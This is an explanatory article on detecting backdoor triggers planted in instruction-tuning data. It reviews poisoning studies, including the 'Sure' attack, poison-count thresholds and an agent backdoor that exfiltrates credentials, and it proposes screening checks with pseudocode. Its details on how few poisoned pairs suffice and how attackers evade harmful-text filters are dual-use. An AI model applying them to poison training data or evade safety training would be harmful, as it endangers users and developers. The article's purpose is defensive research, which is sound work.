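# Detecting backdoor triggers in instruction-tuning data from shared responses and recurring prompt text

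## Backdoors in instruction-tuning data and the job of screening

A language model trained only on web text continues text well but doesn't reliably do what someone asks. To fix this, developers use instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on pairs of prompts and the responses it should give. A pair might have the prompt "Is this review positive or negative? The plot drags and the jokes fall flat." and the response "negative". Another might have a request for a short computer program as the prompt and the program as the response. After training on thousands or millions of such pairs, the model answers new requests in the same way.

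A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from prompt-response pairs someone planted in its instruction-tuning data. The model misbehaves when the prompt contains the trigger, which is a chosen word, phrase or other feature, and behaves normally otherwise. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them. Screening means searching the data for the planted pairs before training on it.

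### Where the pairs come from

Few developers write a whole fine-tuning set themselves. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, tuned a model at Amazon on 9.01 million examples, all taken as released from 17 public datasets. The fine-tuning mixture for the open model Olmo 3 includes 302,406 examples from WildChat, 99,987 from Aya, 89,981 from FLAN and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, according to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). WildChat holds conversations between members of the public and a chatbot service, and volunteers wrote and annotated OpenAssistant, as *ReSURE* (2025) records. FLAN combines many older datasets. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, point to Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection whose organisers encourage anyone to contribute.

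Paid work is the other big source. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Many developers combine sources. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a mix of public data, prompts written by people and synthetic instructions from stronger models, which the developers then filtered for quality, formatting and length.

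### The attacker

So a lot of strangers can each add a little text to a dataset that someone else will train on. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) defines the attacker as one of these people, such as a contractor, an annotator or a dataset provider. The attacker can insert a small number of pairs and choose their wording, but the model's weights, the training settings and the finished product are out of reach. Wan and colleagues assume much the same, with 50 to 500 planted examples in a far larger pool.

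Some suppliers control only part of a prompt-response pair. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) describes the possible arrangements. If a company supplies the examples and asks workers only to write instructions for them, a malicious worker can alter prompts but not responses. If the company fixes the instruction and asks for the text and the answer, the worker can corrupt both. A worker who receives complete prompts and only answers them can only falsify responses.

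It is unclear how often anyone plants backdoors in instruction-tuning data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with the public web. A publisher who trains and releases a backdoored model poses a different problem, since the people who download it usually have no training data to screen.

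### One harmless example, and the terms it explains

Raghuram and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, FLAN-T5-small, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive reviews in the training data. They left the responses unchanged, so each of these reviews was still paired with the correct response, "positive". When they added the same phrase to negative reviews that the model had not seen, it classified 99.23% of them as positive. A model fine-tuned without the planted phrase made that mistake on 9.87%.

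The trigger in this experiment is "tell me seriously", and the target response, which the planted pairs attach to the trigger, is "positive". Each of the 181 altered pairs is a poisoned example, so the poison count is 181. The poison rate is the poison count divided by the size of the dataset. The experimenters give a rate of 5%, but that is 5% of the positive reviews, so the share of the whole dataset is smaller. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 99.23%.

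### Dirty-label, clean-label and benign-label examples

Poisoned examples differ in what the attacker does to the response. The names for the different kinds come from research on classifiers, where the response is called a "label".

In a dirty-label example, the attacker makes the response wrong. For the review about the dragging plot, the attacker adds the trigger phrase at the end and changes the response from "negative" to "positive". The model learns the backdoor quickly, because the trigger is the only part of the prompt that could explain the answer. Dirty-label examples are also the easiest to catch by reading, since anyone can see that the answer is false.

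In clean-label examples, such as the 181 film reviews, the responses are correct. The model still learns the backdoor because the trigger phrase repeatedly appears with the same answer, but each example has less effect. Wan and colleagues compared clean-label and dirty-label examples using the name "James Bond" as the trigger, and measured how often their models labeled negative texts containing the name as positive. The error rate was 92.8% with 100 dirty-label examples, 55.6% with 100 clean-label examples, and 77.6% with 400 clean-label examples.

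Wan and colleagues point out that clean-label poison keeps working even if the developer discards the supplied responses and writes new ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, replaced responses from older models such as GPT-3.5 with new ones from GPT-4.1. This step would remove a false response planted in the data, but it would not stop an attack that puts a trigger phrase at the end of a positive review, because the new response would also be "positive".

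Tan and colleagues add the benign-label example, in which the attacker replaces the proper response with a harmless one. In their experiment, the prompt is a dangerous request plus a trigger word, and the response is the single word "Sure" instead of a refusal. This overlaps somewhat with dirty-label poisoning, because in both cases the response is wrong for the prompt. But the answer in a dirty-label example is visibly false, whereas "Sure" contains nothing that a filter for harmful text could flag.

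### How many poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to state how much poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. On that view, size protects large datasets, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could insert. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

Their main experiment tested pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained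 72 models in total, including three repeats of every combination and some extra runs on half or double the usual amount of text.

Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data installed a backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 documents never did. The number needed did not rise with model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

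They then moved to fine-tuning, the case that matters for screening instruction data. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In a parallel experiment, they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German at the trigger. At all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000), the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

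"Near-constant" is the right word, because dataset size does have a small effect. For the Llama runs Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. To hold ASR fixed while n grows, the product of 0.86^β and log n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log n by 5/3, so 0.86^β must shrink by that factor, which takes log(5/3) / log(1/0.86), or about 3.4, more poisoned examples. A hundred times more data costs the attacker three or four extra pairs. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their results about as well, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but the weak dependence on n is plain in the raw results too.

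The constant varies between attacks and depends on training settings. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of the step the model takes after each batch of examples) to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also matters, since the backdoor almost disappeared when all the poisoned examples came first and a long stretch of clean data followed.

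The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs may depend most on the behaviour being taught. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, a model that runs commands on a computer, to add a hidden command that sends out the user's credentials once the system date reaches a certain year. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, again predicted success. But the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. So 50 is a fair working figure for simple backdoors, but it doesn't hold for every backdoor.

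The poison rate is therefore a poor guide to danger. Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of a set of 1,000 and 0.05% of a set of 100,000, but they do about the same harm in both. A screener who ignores any pattern that covers less than 0.1% of the data could catch the attack in the small set but would miss it in the large one. Spot checks also become less reliable as the set grows. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from a set of 10,000 would contain five of the 50 on average, but in a set as large as the one Chang and colleagues used, the chance that the sample contains any is about 1 in 180. Nobody in these experiments fine-tuned on millions of examples, so it is an extrapolation that 50 would still be enough at that size. Screeners do better to check whether a few dozen examples share something odd, however large the set.

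### Reading one example, or the whole set

The obvious way to screen is to check each pair individually, for example by running a toxicity filter over the responses or having people read them. This works against crude poisoning, and Raghuram and colleagues expect both human inspectors and statistical tests to detect mismatched dirty-label pairs fairly easily.

Screening pairs one at a time fails when no single pair is wrong. A glowing film review that ends in "tell me seriously" and has the response "positive" is slightly clumsy, but the response is correct and clumsy sentences are common in real data. A toxicity filter would pass all 181 of these pairs, and so would the routine checks in large pipelines. Chang and colleagues checked their examples for broken formatting and for overlap with the benchmarks they planned to report, and the overlap check removed 4,187 examples. A well-formatted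 review with those three extra words at the end would pass both checks.

The 181 pairs look very strange side by side, though, because unrelated reviews end in the same three words and all have the same response. Tan and colleagues recommend looking for many diverse prompts that share one short response, and for text that recurs at the start or end of prompts. The number of poisoned examples helps the defender, because an attacker who needs dozens of them to teach one rule usually has to repeat something dozens of times. But some backdoors leave no recurring trigger text.

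Whole-set checks can flag clean data, because clean data also contains repetition. A sentiment dataset, for example, contains thousands of legitimate reviews with the response "positive". When Chang and colleagues searched their examples for text from one coding benchmark, they got 11,874 matches, traced them to boilerplate test code from a single task, and kept the examples. Repetition is a reason to look closer, but a screener also needs a way to tell suspicious repetition from ordinary repetition.

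### Counting the mistakes

Two rates measure how well a check separates poisoned examples from clean ones. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags.

If a dataset grows while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, a check needs a lower false positive rate to remain useful. In a set of 10,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones, a check with a 1% false positive rate flags about 100 clean examples. Even if it also finds every poisoned one, two thirds of the flagged examples are clean. That is still workable, since a person can read 150 pairs in an afternoon, or the developer can delete them all and lose 1% of the clean data. In a set of a million examples with the same 50 poisoned ones, the check flags about 10,000 clean examples, and only about one flag in 200 is correct.

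Wan and colleagues measured this trade-off for a check that scores examples one at a time. They trained a model for two epochs (passes through the data) on roughly 5,000 examples, 100 of them dirty-label, then ranked all the examples by loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the given response. Wrong responses should be hard to predict and so rank near the top. To remove half of the poison, they had to discard the top 6.3% of the data, around 300 examples to get rid of 50. The result depended heavily on how long the model was trained. After six epochs, they would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of the poison.

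Although screening caught only half of the poisoned examples, retraining on the remaining data cut the attack success rate from 92.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped by 3.0%. If a backdoor needs some minimum number of poisoned examples, a screener can prevent it without finding them all. The number it can safely miss depends on the training settings. At the highest learning rate that Souly and colleagues tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work.

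## The "Sure" experiment: a backdoor whose training examples look harmless

The most direct way to make a model obey dangerous requests when it sees a trigger is to train it on dangerous answers, as Souly and colleagues did in their Llama experiment. A filter for harmful text has a good chance of catching such examples. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) filtered the data from five published attacks of this kind with DuoGuard, a model that detects unsafe text, and this removed nearly all the poisoned examples. One of the attacks, which starts every poisoned prompt with "Discussing OpenAI", succeeded on 72.5% of triggered requests when Llama-3-8B was trained on the unfiltered data, and on 0.83% after filtering.

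Tan and colleagues asked whether an attacker could leave out the harmful answers and use only the benign response "Sure". A filter on the prompts would still flag the dangerous requests, but it would also flag legitimate safety data, which consists of dangerous requests followed by refusals.

### How they built the training data

Tan and colleagues started with a public collection of 5,000 harmful requests. They gave each one to the model before any fine-tuning and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the reply as safe or unsafe. They then poisoned some of the requests that the model had handled safely by adding one trigger word to the end of each and setting the response to "Sure".

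They then took an equal number of other harmful requests, left the trigger word off, and paired them with the model's own refusals. Ordinary instruction data made up the rest of the set. Souly and colleagues used the same arrangement, and the main change here is that "Sure" replaces the harmful answer.

The refusals keep the backdoor hidden, because they teach the model to refuse dangerous requests that don't contain the trigger. When Kong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on harmful answers with the trigger word "BadMagic", the model also complied with 70% of dangerous requests that didn't contain the word, which any routine safety test would notice. When they made refusals 10% of the training data, that figure fell to 5%, while success with the trigger only dropped from 75% to about 62%. A screener can't treat the refusals as a warning sign, though, because a careful developer would add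 them too.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. They tried "make", "xylophone" and the Chinese character 囧 as triggers. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service on sets of 1,000 and 2,500 examples, with up to 400 poisoned. They describe the poison rate as below 1%, but the higher poison counts exceed that, especially in the smaller sets.

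They tested each Llama model on 100 new harmful requests that it had refused before fine-tuning, giving it each request with and without the trigger word. Because the original model had refused all of them, any harmful answer had to come from the fine-tuning. They recorded the "sure rate" (the share of replies that begin with "Sure") and the attack success rate (the share that GPT-4o graded as unsafe). They ran every Llama configuration three times and reported the median.

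### What the Llama models did

With the trigger, the sure rate jumped to nearly 100% as the poison count went from 20 to 50. Without the trigger, it was erratic at low poison counts and settled close to zero by 50 to 100. The pattern was similar for both models and at every dataset size, which fits the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found.

Attack success followed roughly the same curve, but less regularly. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it climbed quickly once the number of poisoned examples passed about 50 and levelled off at around 80%, while the rate of unsafe replies without the trigger stayed under 15%. Past the threshold, the trigger made an unsafe reply about five times as likely on average.

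The fine-tuned models output "Sure" almost every time and continued with a harmful answer in 60–80% of cases. No training example demonstrated this, since every poisoned response ended after one word. The harmful knowledge came from earlier training, and the backdoor only had to stop the models from refusing.

The choice of trigger made very little difference to attack success. The one visible effect was that, with fewer than 100 poisoned examples, models trained with "make" produced "Sure" more erratically on prompts without the trigger, perhaps because "make" is common in ordinary prompts. Screening for rare words would catch triggers like "xylophone" and 囧 but miss "make", which works about as well.

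### What GPT-3.5 did

GPT-3.5 also crossed a threshold at about 50 poisoned examples, but above that number it replied "Sure" and stopped. Its attack success rate with the trigger was close to zero. In the runs with 1,000 training examples, the model was safer with the trigger, because about 15% of its replies to requests without it were unsafe. With 2,500 examples, that rate fell to almost zero.

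Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's heavier safety training had separated agreeing to a request from carrying it out. This is possible, but they didn't test it. GPT-3.5 may simply have learned the poisoned examples more faithfully, since they teach a model to reply "Sure" and stop. The training settings also differed, because OpenAI's service picks its own learning rate.

Whichever explanation is right, the poisoned examples had the same form in both cases. So someone who screens a dataset before training can't tell from such examples whether they will produce a dangerous model or one that replies "Sure" and stops.

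### Why one word can be enough

A theory from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) helps explain the Llama results. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When they forced a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training to start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so this opening alone had most of the effect of safety training.

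Conversely, when Qi and colleagues forced safety-trained models to begin their replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. On this account, a model that has learned to open with "Sure" has already passed the point where it would normally refuse.

They also fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs and found that this changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens. That makes it less surprising that a one-word response could do so much damage.

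The theory can't fully explain the result, because GPT-3.5 opened with "Sure" but gave no harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tested harmful openings using the start of a real harmful answer, which pushes the model toward harmful output much more strongly than "Sure" alone.

### When the prompts are harmless too

Tan and colleagues also ran a version with no harmful text in the training data. They removed all the dangerous requests, including those paired with refusals, and attached "xylophone" and "Sure" to ordinary prompts. The backdoor now needed about 150 poisoned examples. Past that point, the models again said "Sure" to nearly every triggered request. However, the 1-billion-parameter Llama gave a harmful answer to only about 20% of them, compared with about 5% without the trigger, and GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers stayed near zero.

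Kong and colleagues had tried something close to this several months earlier and reported it as a failure. They fine-tuned four models for 20 epochs on 500 examples each, 50 of them poisoned. One variant of the attack taught only the word "Sure", and many of the resulting replies began with "Sure" followed by a refusal. The table gives that variant's attack success rate according to two automated judges. The first counts a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot", and the second is GPT-4o, which grades the reply's content.

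| Model | Keyword judge | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| InternLM-3-8B | 17.5% | 10.8% |

Tan and colleagues also used GPT-4o, so their results should be compared with the GPT-4o column. Kong and colleagues got success rates of 6–13%, against 80% in the main "Sure" experiment. Most of the gap probably comes from the prompts, because success fell to 20% when Tan and colleagues switched to harmless ones, even with three times as many poisoned examples as Kong and colleagues used. But the two teams also used different models, numbers of epochs and grading instructions, so the comparison is imperfect.

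Kong and colleagues' attack worked better when the poisoned responses were full, helpful answers. Every answer opened with the same agreeable sentence and continued in numbered steps. GPT-4o judged 73–79% of the triggered attacks successful across the four models. Filtering with DuoGuard did not stop the attack, and the success rate for Llama-3-8B after filtering was 86.7%.

The responses in these examples can all differ, so a search for repeated whole responses would miss them, but a search for repeated openings would find them. The prompts still all end with the same eight-token string.

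### How far the results reach

The sure rate is the most reliable number, since it only requires checking how a reply begins. The attack success rate depends on GPT-4o's grading of which replies are unsafe, and Tan and colleagues didn't check its grades against human grades. The table above shows how much two judges can disagree about the same model. With 100 test requests, chance could also move a rate of 80% by about eight points in either direction.

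The models are small and old by now. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026, which makes the GPT-3.5 half of the experiment hard for anyone outside the company to repeat. Tan and colleagues expect the overall pattern to hold in other model families, but they leave the testing to others.

They also put the trigger only at the end of the prompt. They compared prompts that had the trigger with prompts that had no added word, so the results don't show whether another word at the end would have worked as well. Souly and colleagues tested their own backdoors with similar-looking but different triggers, and their models mostly kept refusing.

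### The two checks

Tan and colleagues recommend checking for a one-token response shared by diverse prompts and for text that recurs at the start or end of prompts. The poisoned pairs in their main experiment have both features. They also advise giving extra attention to groups of prompts that concern safety, but that would be a mistake when looking for the harmless-prompt version of the backdoor, which contains no such prompts.

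They warn that an attacker could use several trigger words instead of one, so that each recurs less often, and cite evidence that using several triggers can make a backdoor stronger. They also suggest defences for later stages, such as identifying the trigger and then retraining the model to refuse, or running a second safety check whenever a reply to a risky request starts with "Sure".

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully implement or benchmark any of these defences, and they report no detection rate or false positive rate for either check. It's also easy for people to design a check that fits an attack they built themselves. Their experiments establish that poisoned examples of this kind work and have two things in common, but they don't show how well a screener could pick them out of thousands of ordinary pairs, which have plenty in common too.

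### An invented dataset of 10,000 pairs

A made-up dataset helps show what each check would find. It copies the main "Sure" experiment at its largest size, with a poison count of 50, and adds some ordinary pairs that a crude check might mistake for poison.

| Number of pairs | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Unsafe request ending in "xylophone" | "Sure" |
| 50 | Unsafe request without the word | A refusal |
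| 10 | Ordinary request that "Sure" properly answers | "Sure" |
| 2 | Ordinary prompt with "xylophone" in the middle | An ordinary answer |
| 400 | Favourable review, then a closing question | "Positive" |
| 400 | Unfavourable review, then the same question | "Negative" |
| 9,088 | Other ordinary prompts | Ordinary answers |

The pairs in the first row are the poison, so the poison rate is 0.5%. The refusals in the second row come from the same attacker but are harmless in themselves. The other 9,900 pairs are ordinary.

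In a clean pair, "Sure" might answer the question "Can you proofread a letter if I paste it in next?" One of the two clean prompts that contain "xylophone" might list instruments for a school band. In total, 60 pairs have the response "Sure" and 52 prompts contain "xylophone".

The 800 reviews all end with "Is this review positive or negative?" Like the poisoned examples, they have a shared ending and one-word responses, and there are sixteen times as many of them. But their responses are split evenly between two answers, while every prompt that ends in "xylophone" has the response "Sure".

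## Grouping diverse prompts that share one short response

A screener who doesn't know that "xylophone" is the trigger can still find the poisoned pairs in the invented dataset by starting from the responses. A short response usually answers one kind of question, such as "Positive" for a question about a review or "Paris" for a question about a place. When the same word follows fifty largely unrelated requests, something other than the requests probably explains it.

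Tan and colleagues propose this check in one sentence and leave the details open, and no published benchmark of it seems to exist.

### The steps

The screener first normalises every response, which means putting it in lower case and removing spaces and punctuation from both ends. "Sure", "sure." and "Sure!" then become the same text. Pairs with the same normalised response form a response group. The screener keeps the groups that have a short response and enough members, measures how diverse each group's prompts are, and reads the most diverse groups first. In pseudocode:

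```
for each (prompt, response) in dataset:
    key = normalise(response)
    add prompt to groups[key]

for each key in groups:
    if word_count(key) <= 10 and size(groups[key]) >= 20:
        sample = up to 1,000 random prompts from groups[key]
        score[key] = diversity(sample)

sort the scored groups, most diverse first
for each of the top 50 groups:
    show the reviewer the response and 20 random prompts
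```

These thresholds are judgement calls. The ten-word limit allows for stock refusals as well as one-word answers. The minimum of 20 is well below the roughly 50 poisoned examples that simple backdoors usually need. Normalising occasionally groups responses that don't belong together (the programming language "C#" becomes "c", the same as option C in a quiz), so the reviewer should see the original text.

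Sorting the pairs into groups takes one pass through the data. The program uses a hash table to find the right group for a response without comparing it with all the others, so doubling the data roughly doubles the work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, warn that clustering every response in a large dataset can run out of memory and give unstable results. Exact grouping avoids both problems. Running the prompts through a language model to measure their diversity takes the most computation, but the cap of 1,000 prompts per group limits it. With 500 groups to score, the model processes at most 500,000 prompts, however large the dataset is.

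### Two measures of diversity

One measure uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. For a group of m prompts with embeddings e₁ to eₘ, the measure is one minus the average cosine similarity:

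D = 1 − [2 / (m(m − 1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

A group of identical prompts has D = 0, and a group of unrelated ones has D close to 1. For 1,000 prompts the formula asks for 499,500 comparisons, but there is a shortcut. If every embedding has length 1, the squared length of their sum s equals m plus twice the total of the pairwise cosines. Therefore

D = 1 − (|s|² − m) / (m(m − 1))

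and the program only has to add up the embeddings once.

D differs little between a fairly diverse group and a very diverse one. Suppose prompts on the same topic have identical embeddings and prompts on different topics have a cosine similarity of 0. A large group spread evenly over k topics then has D ≈ 1 − 1/k, which is 0.90 for 10 topics and 0.98 for 50.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 measures, including this one. They built series of 10,000-item datasets in which only one thing increased: the number of topics, the evenness of the spread, or the distance between topics. They then checked whether each measure ordered the datasets correctly. Average pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did well on simulated data. On sentences from Wikipedia, its average correlation with the correct order was only about half as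 high, and they advise against using it. Graph Entropy did best overall, followed by the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. In the simplified example above, the Vendi Score would be 10 for one group and 50 for the other.

D is probably good enough for a first pass, because a screener mainly needs to tell a group of prompts about one task from a group covering many. That is easier than ranking a group with 40 topics below one with 50. But D hides repetition. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* that the sum of pairwise distances doesn't properly reflect duplicated examples, because the most distant pairs dominate the total. If half of a large group were copies of one request and the other half were unrelated prompts, D would still be about 0.75.

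The other measure is entropy, which describes how evenly the group spreads over topics or tasks. If p_k is the share of the group's prompts in category k, then

H = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

H is 0 when all the prompts fall in one category and log₂ k when they spread evenly over k categories. The categories can come from the dataset's own task labels. When a dataset has no such labels, Yang and colleagues cluster the embeddings and treat each cluster as a category. Tagging models of the kind *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024) describes can also supply categories by labeling each instruction with features such as its task and domain.

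Entropy ignores differences within a category and treats all categories as equally far apart, so two categories of film review count as being as different as cookery and tax law. The score therefore depends on how the categories are chosen. All the poisoned prompts in the main "Sure" experiment are dangerous requests, so they would look uniform to a labeller with a single category for unsafe requests, but varied if labelled by subject. Entropy also depends on group size, because a group of 60 prompts can't score above log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. Comparing each group with a random sample of the same size from the whole dataset corrects for this.

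### Ranking the groups in the invented dataset

Suppose pairs of reviews in the invented dataset have an average cosine similarity of 0.60, because the reviews resemble each other and end with the same question, while pairs of prompts from the "Sure" group average 0.15. Suppose also that the 50 poisoned requests cover ten subjects evenly and the ten clean "Sure" prompts cover ten other subjects. Finally, suppose the 50 refusals in the table all have the same wording and cover the same ten subjects as the poisoned requests.

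| Response | Pairs | D | Entropy by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 400 | 0.40 | 0 bits |
| "Negative" | 400 | 0.40 | 0 bits |
| "Sure" | 60 | 0.85 | 4.0 bits |
| Stock refusal | 50 | 0.85 | 3.3 bits |

Ranked by size alone, the "Positive" and "Negative" groups come first. Both diversity measures reverse the order, because all 800 reviews belong to one task. Size should only serve as a minimum threshold, because multiplying it by diversity would put the review groups first again, with 400 × 0.40 = 160 against 60 × 0.85 = 51 for the "Sure" group. If unsafe requests were a single category, the entropy of the "Sure" group would drop to 1.2 bits, which is still higher than that of the review groups.

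The refusals are a warning, however. They score almost the same as the poison, and they are exactly what a safe model should say.

### Where legitimate short responses come from

The invented dataset is easy for the check because each of its big groups comes from one task. In real collections, many tasks share the same answers. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) describe 1,616 tasks of 76 types in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, with five million examples in total and an average of 3,106 per task. They capped each task at 6,500 examples and used an automatic test to check that no task's answers were heavily imbalanced. A yes/no task of average size would therefore contribute about 1,500 examples with the response "Yes", thirty times as many as a typical attack needs. Ten such tasks would put 15,000 examples in the group, perhaps on ten different subjects.

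Short answers like these are common in Natural Instructions and FLAN. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted examples from both datasets by the ratio of response length to prompt length, then split each dataset into three parts with equal numbers of tokens. In the two parts with the lowest ratios, the median answer was one token long for Natural Instructions and three for FLAN. Many of the Natural Instructions answers were "Yes", "No", "positive", an option letter or a short name copied from a passage.

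In the full FLAN collection, 120 million of 396 million examples have a one-token answer, according to Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*. Many of these come from a few large datasets. At the same rate, about 27,000 of the 89,981 FLAN examples in Olmo 3's mixture would have one-token answers.

The evidence for the Alpaca dataset is indirect, because there seems to be no published count of its repeated responses. *CASTILLO* (2025) describes Alpaca as 52,000 demonstrations made with self-instruct techniques, in which a language model writes both the instructions and the answers. In the original *Self-Instruct* (2022) data, 11,584 of 52,445 instructions are classification tasks, so about a fifth probably call for a label as the answer. Outputs in that data average 18.9 words. There also seems to be no published count for Dolly, a smaller dataset that Databricks employees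 wrote by hand.

Multiple-choice questions are the hardest case for a diversity score. The response "B" can follow a question about chemistry, law or football, so the prompts that share it are as diverse as those in any poisoned group. In a mixed dataset, "B", "Yes" and "No" could easily rank above "Sure".

Stock refusals have the same problem. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorted more than 8,600 refusals from public fine-tuning datasets into 16 categories. Besides dangerous requests, these include requests for something the model can't do, such as producing an image, and requests with missing information. A single stock phrase can therefore follow many different kinds of prompt. Grouping identical responses won't catch all refusals, because many are worded individually. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a public safety-tuning set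 and found that most of the refusals went on to give a reason.

Some developers already remove stock refusals for other reasons. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used a keyword filter to delete responses with phrases such as "I apologize, but" from a public mixture, leaving about 300,000 examples. The purpose was to keep the model from learning contradictory refusals. A screener could use a similar filter to set refusals aside before ranking the groups.

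Because the reviewer judges whole groups, they can dismiss a false positive of 15,000 "Yes" answers in a minute or two. This check is poorly suited to automatic deletion, which would remove all 15,000 good examples.

A suspicious group can also arise without an attacker. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate chunks, each with its own habits of phrasing, and a model can learn accidental links between phrasing and behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes many such cases. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", for example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. The paper traces many similar failures in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to patterns in that data. Fifty unrelated prompts with the same curt answer may therefore be the result of sloppy data collection rather than an attack, which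 is still worth fixing.

### Comparing responses within a task

A response of "Yes" is strange when the prompt asks for an essay, but not when it asks a yes/no question. A screener can therefore measure the usual response length for each task and remove from every group the prompts whose tasks normally get short responses. This removes most of the "Yes", "B" and "Positive" examples and leaves prompts whose responses are unusually short for their task. Super-NaturalInstructions already includes the task labels needed for this. Chat logs like WildChat would need a model to label the tasks, and its mistakes would carry over into the check.

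This remedy can also fail because of the choice of labels. In the invented dataset, the task "unsafe requests" would contain 50 prompts with the response "Sure" and 50 with a refusal. If the refusals are brief, this looks like a balanced classification task with two answers, and the screener would remove the poisoned examples along with the reviews. Labels that describe what the user wants, such as instructions, an explanation or a piece of code, avoid this problem because ordinary examples of those tasks have long responses.

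Grouping prompts by response does not help detect clean-label poison within a classification task. The 181 film reviews that Raghuram and colleagues altered would all be in the "positive" group with ordinary reviews, and neither their answers nor their topic would be unusual. Detecting them requires a score that links particular phrases to particular responses.

### Asking whether the response answers the prompt

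A more direct remedy is to test whether the response does what the prompt asks. This test would accept "B" as a response to a multiple-choice question but flag "Sure" as a response to a request for step-by-step instructions.

The test that needs the least computation is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response. Necula and colleagues computed this "alignment" for every example to measure data quality, not to find poison. It is a weak test for short responses, because an answer such as "B" shares almost no meaning with its question. In Natural Instructions, alignment also partly tracked length, with 48.7% of the examples with the longest responses relative to their prompts falling in the top third for alignment. A screener who flagged low alignment in that dataset would probably flag many correct one-word answers.

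Another approach is to have a separate model answer each prompt and compare its answer with the response in the dataset. Chen and colleagues do this as the first stage of a method for longer responses. Their reference model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the model they want to protect, and they flag an example as suspicious if its response overlaps too little with the reference answer. The reference model can be weak, but the same attacker must not have poisoned it. They measure overlap by counting shared two-word sequences, and a one-word response has none, so short responses need a different comparison.

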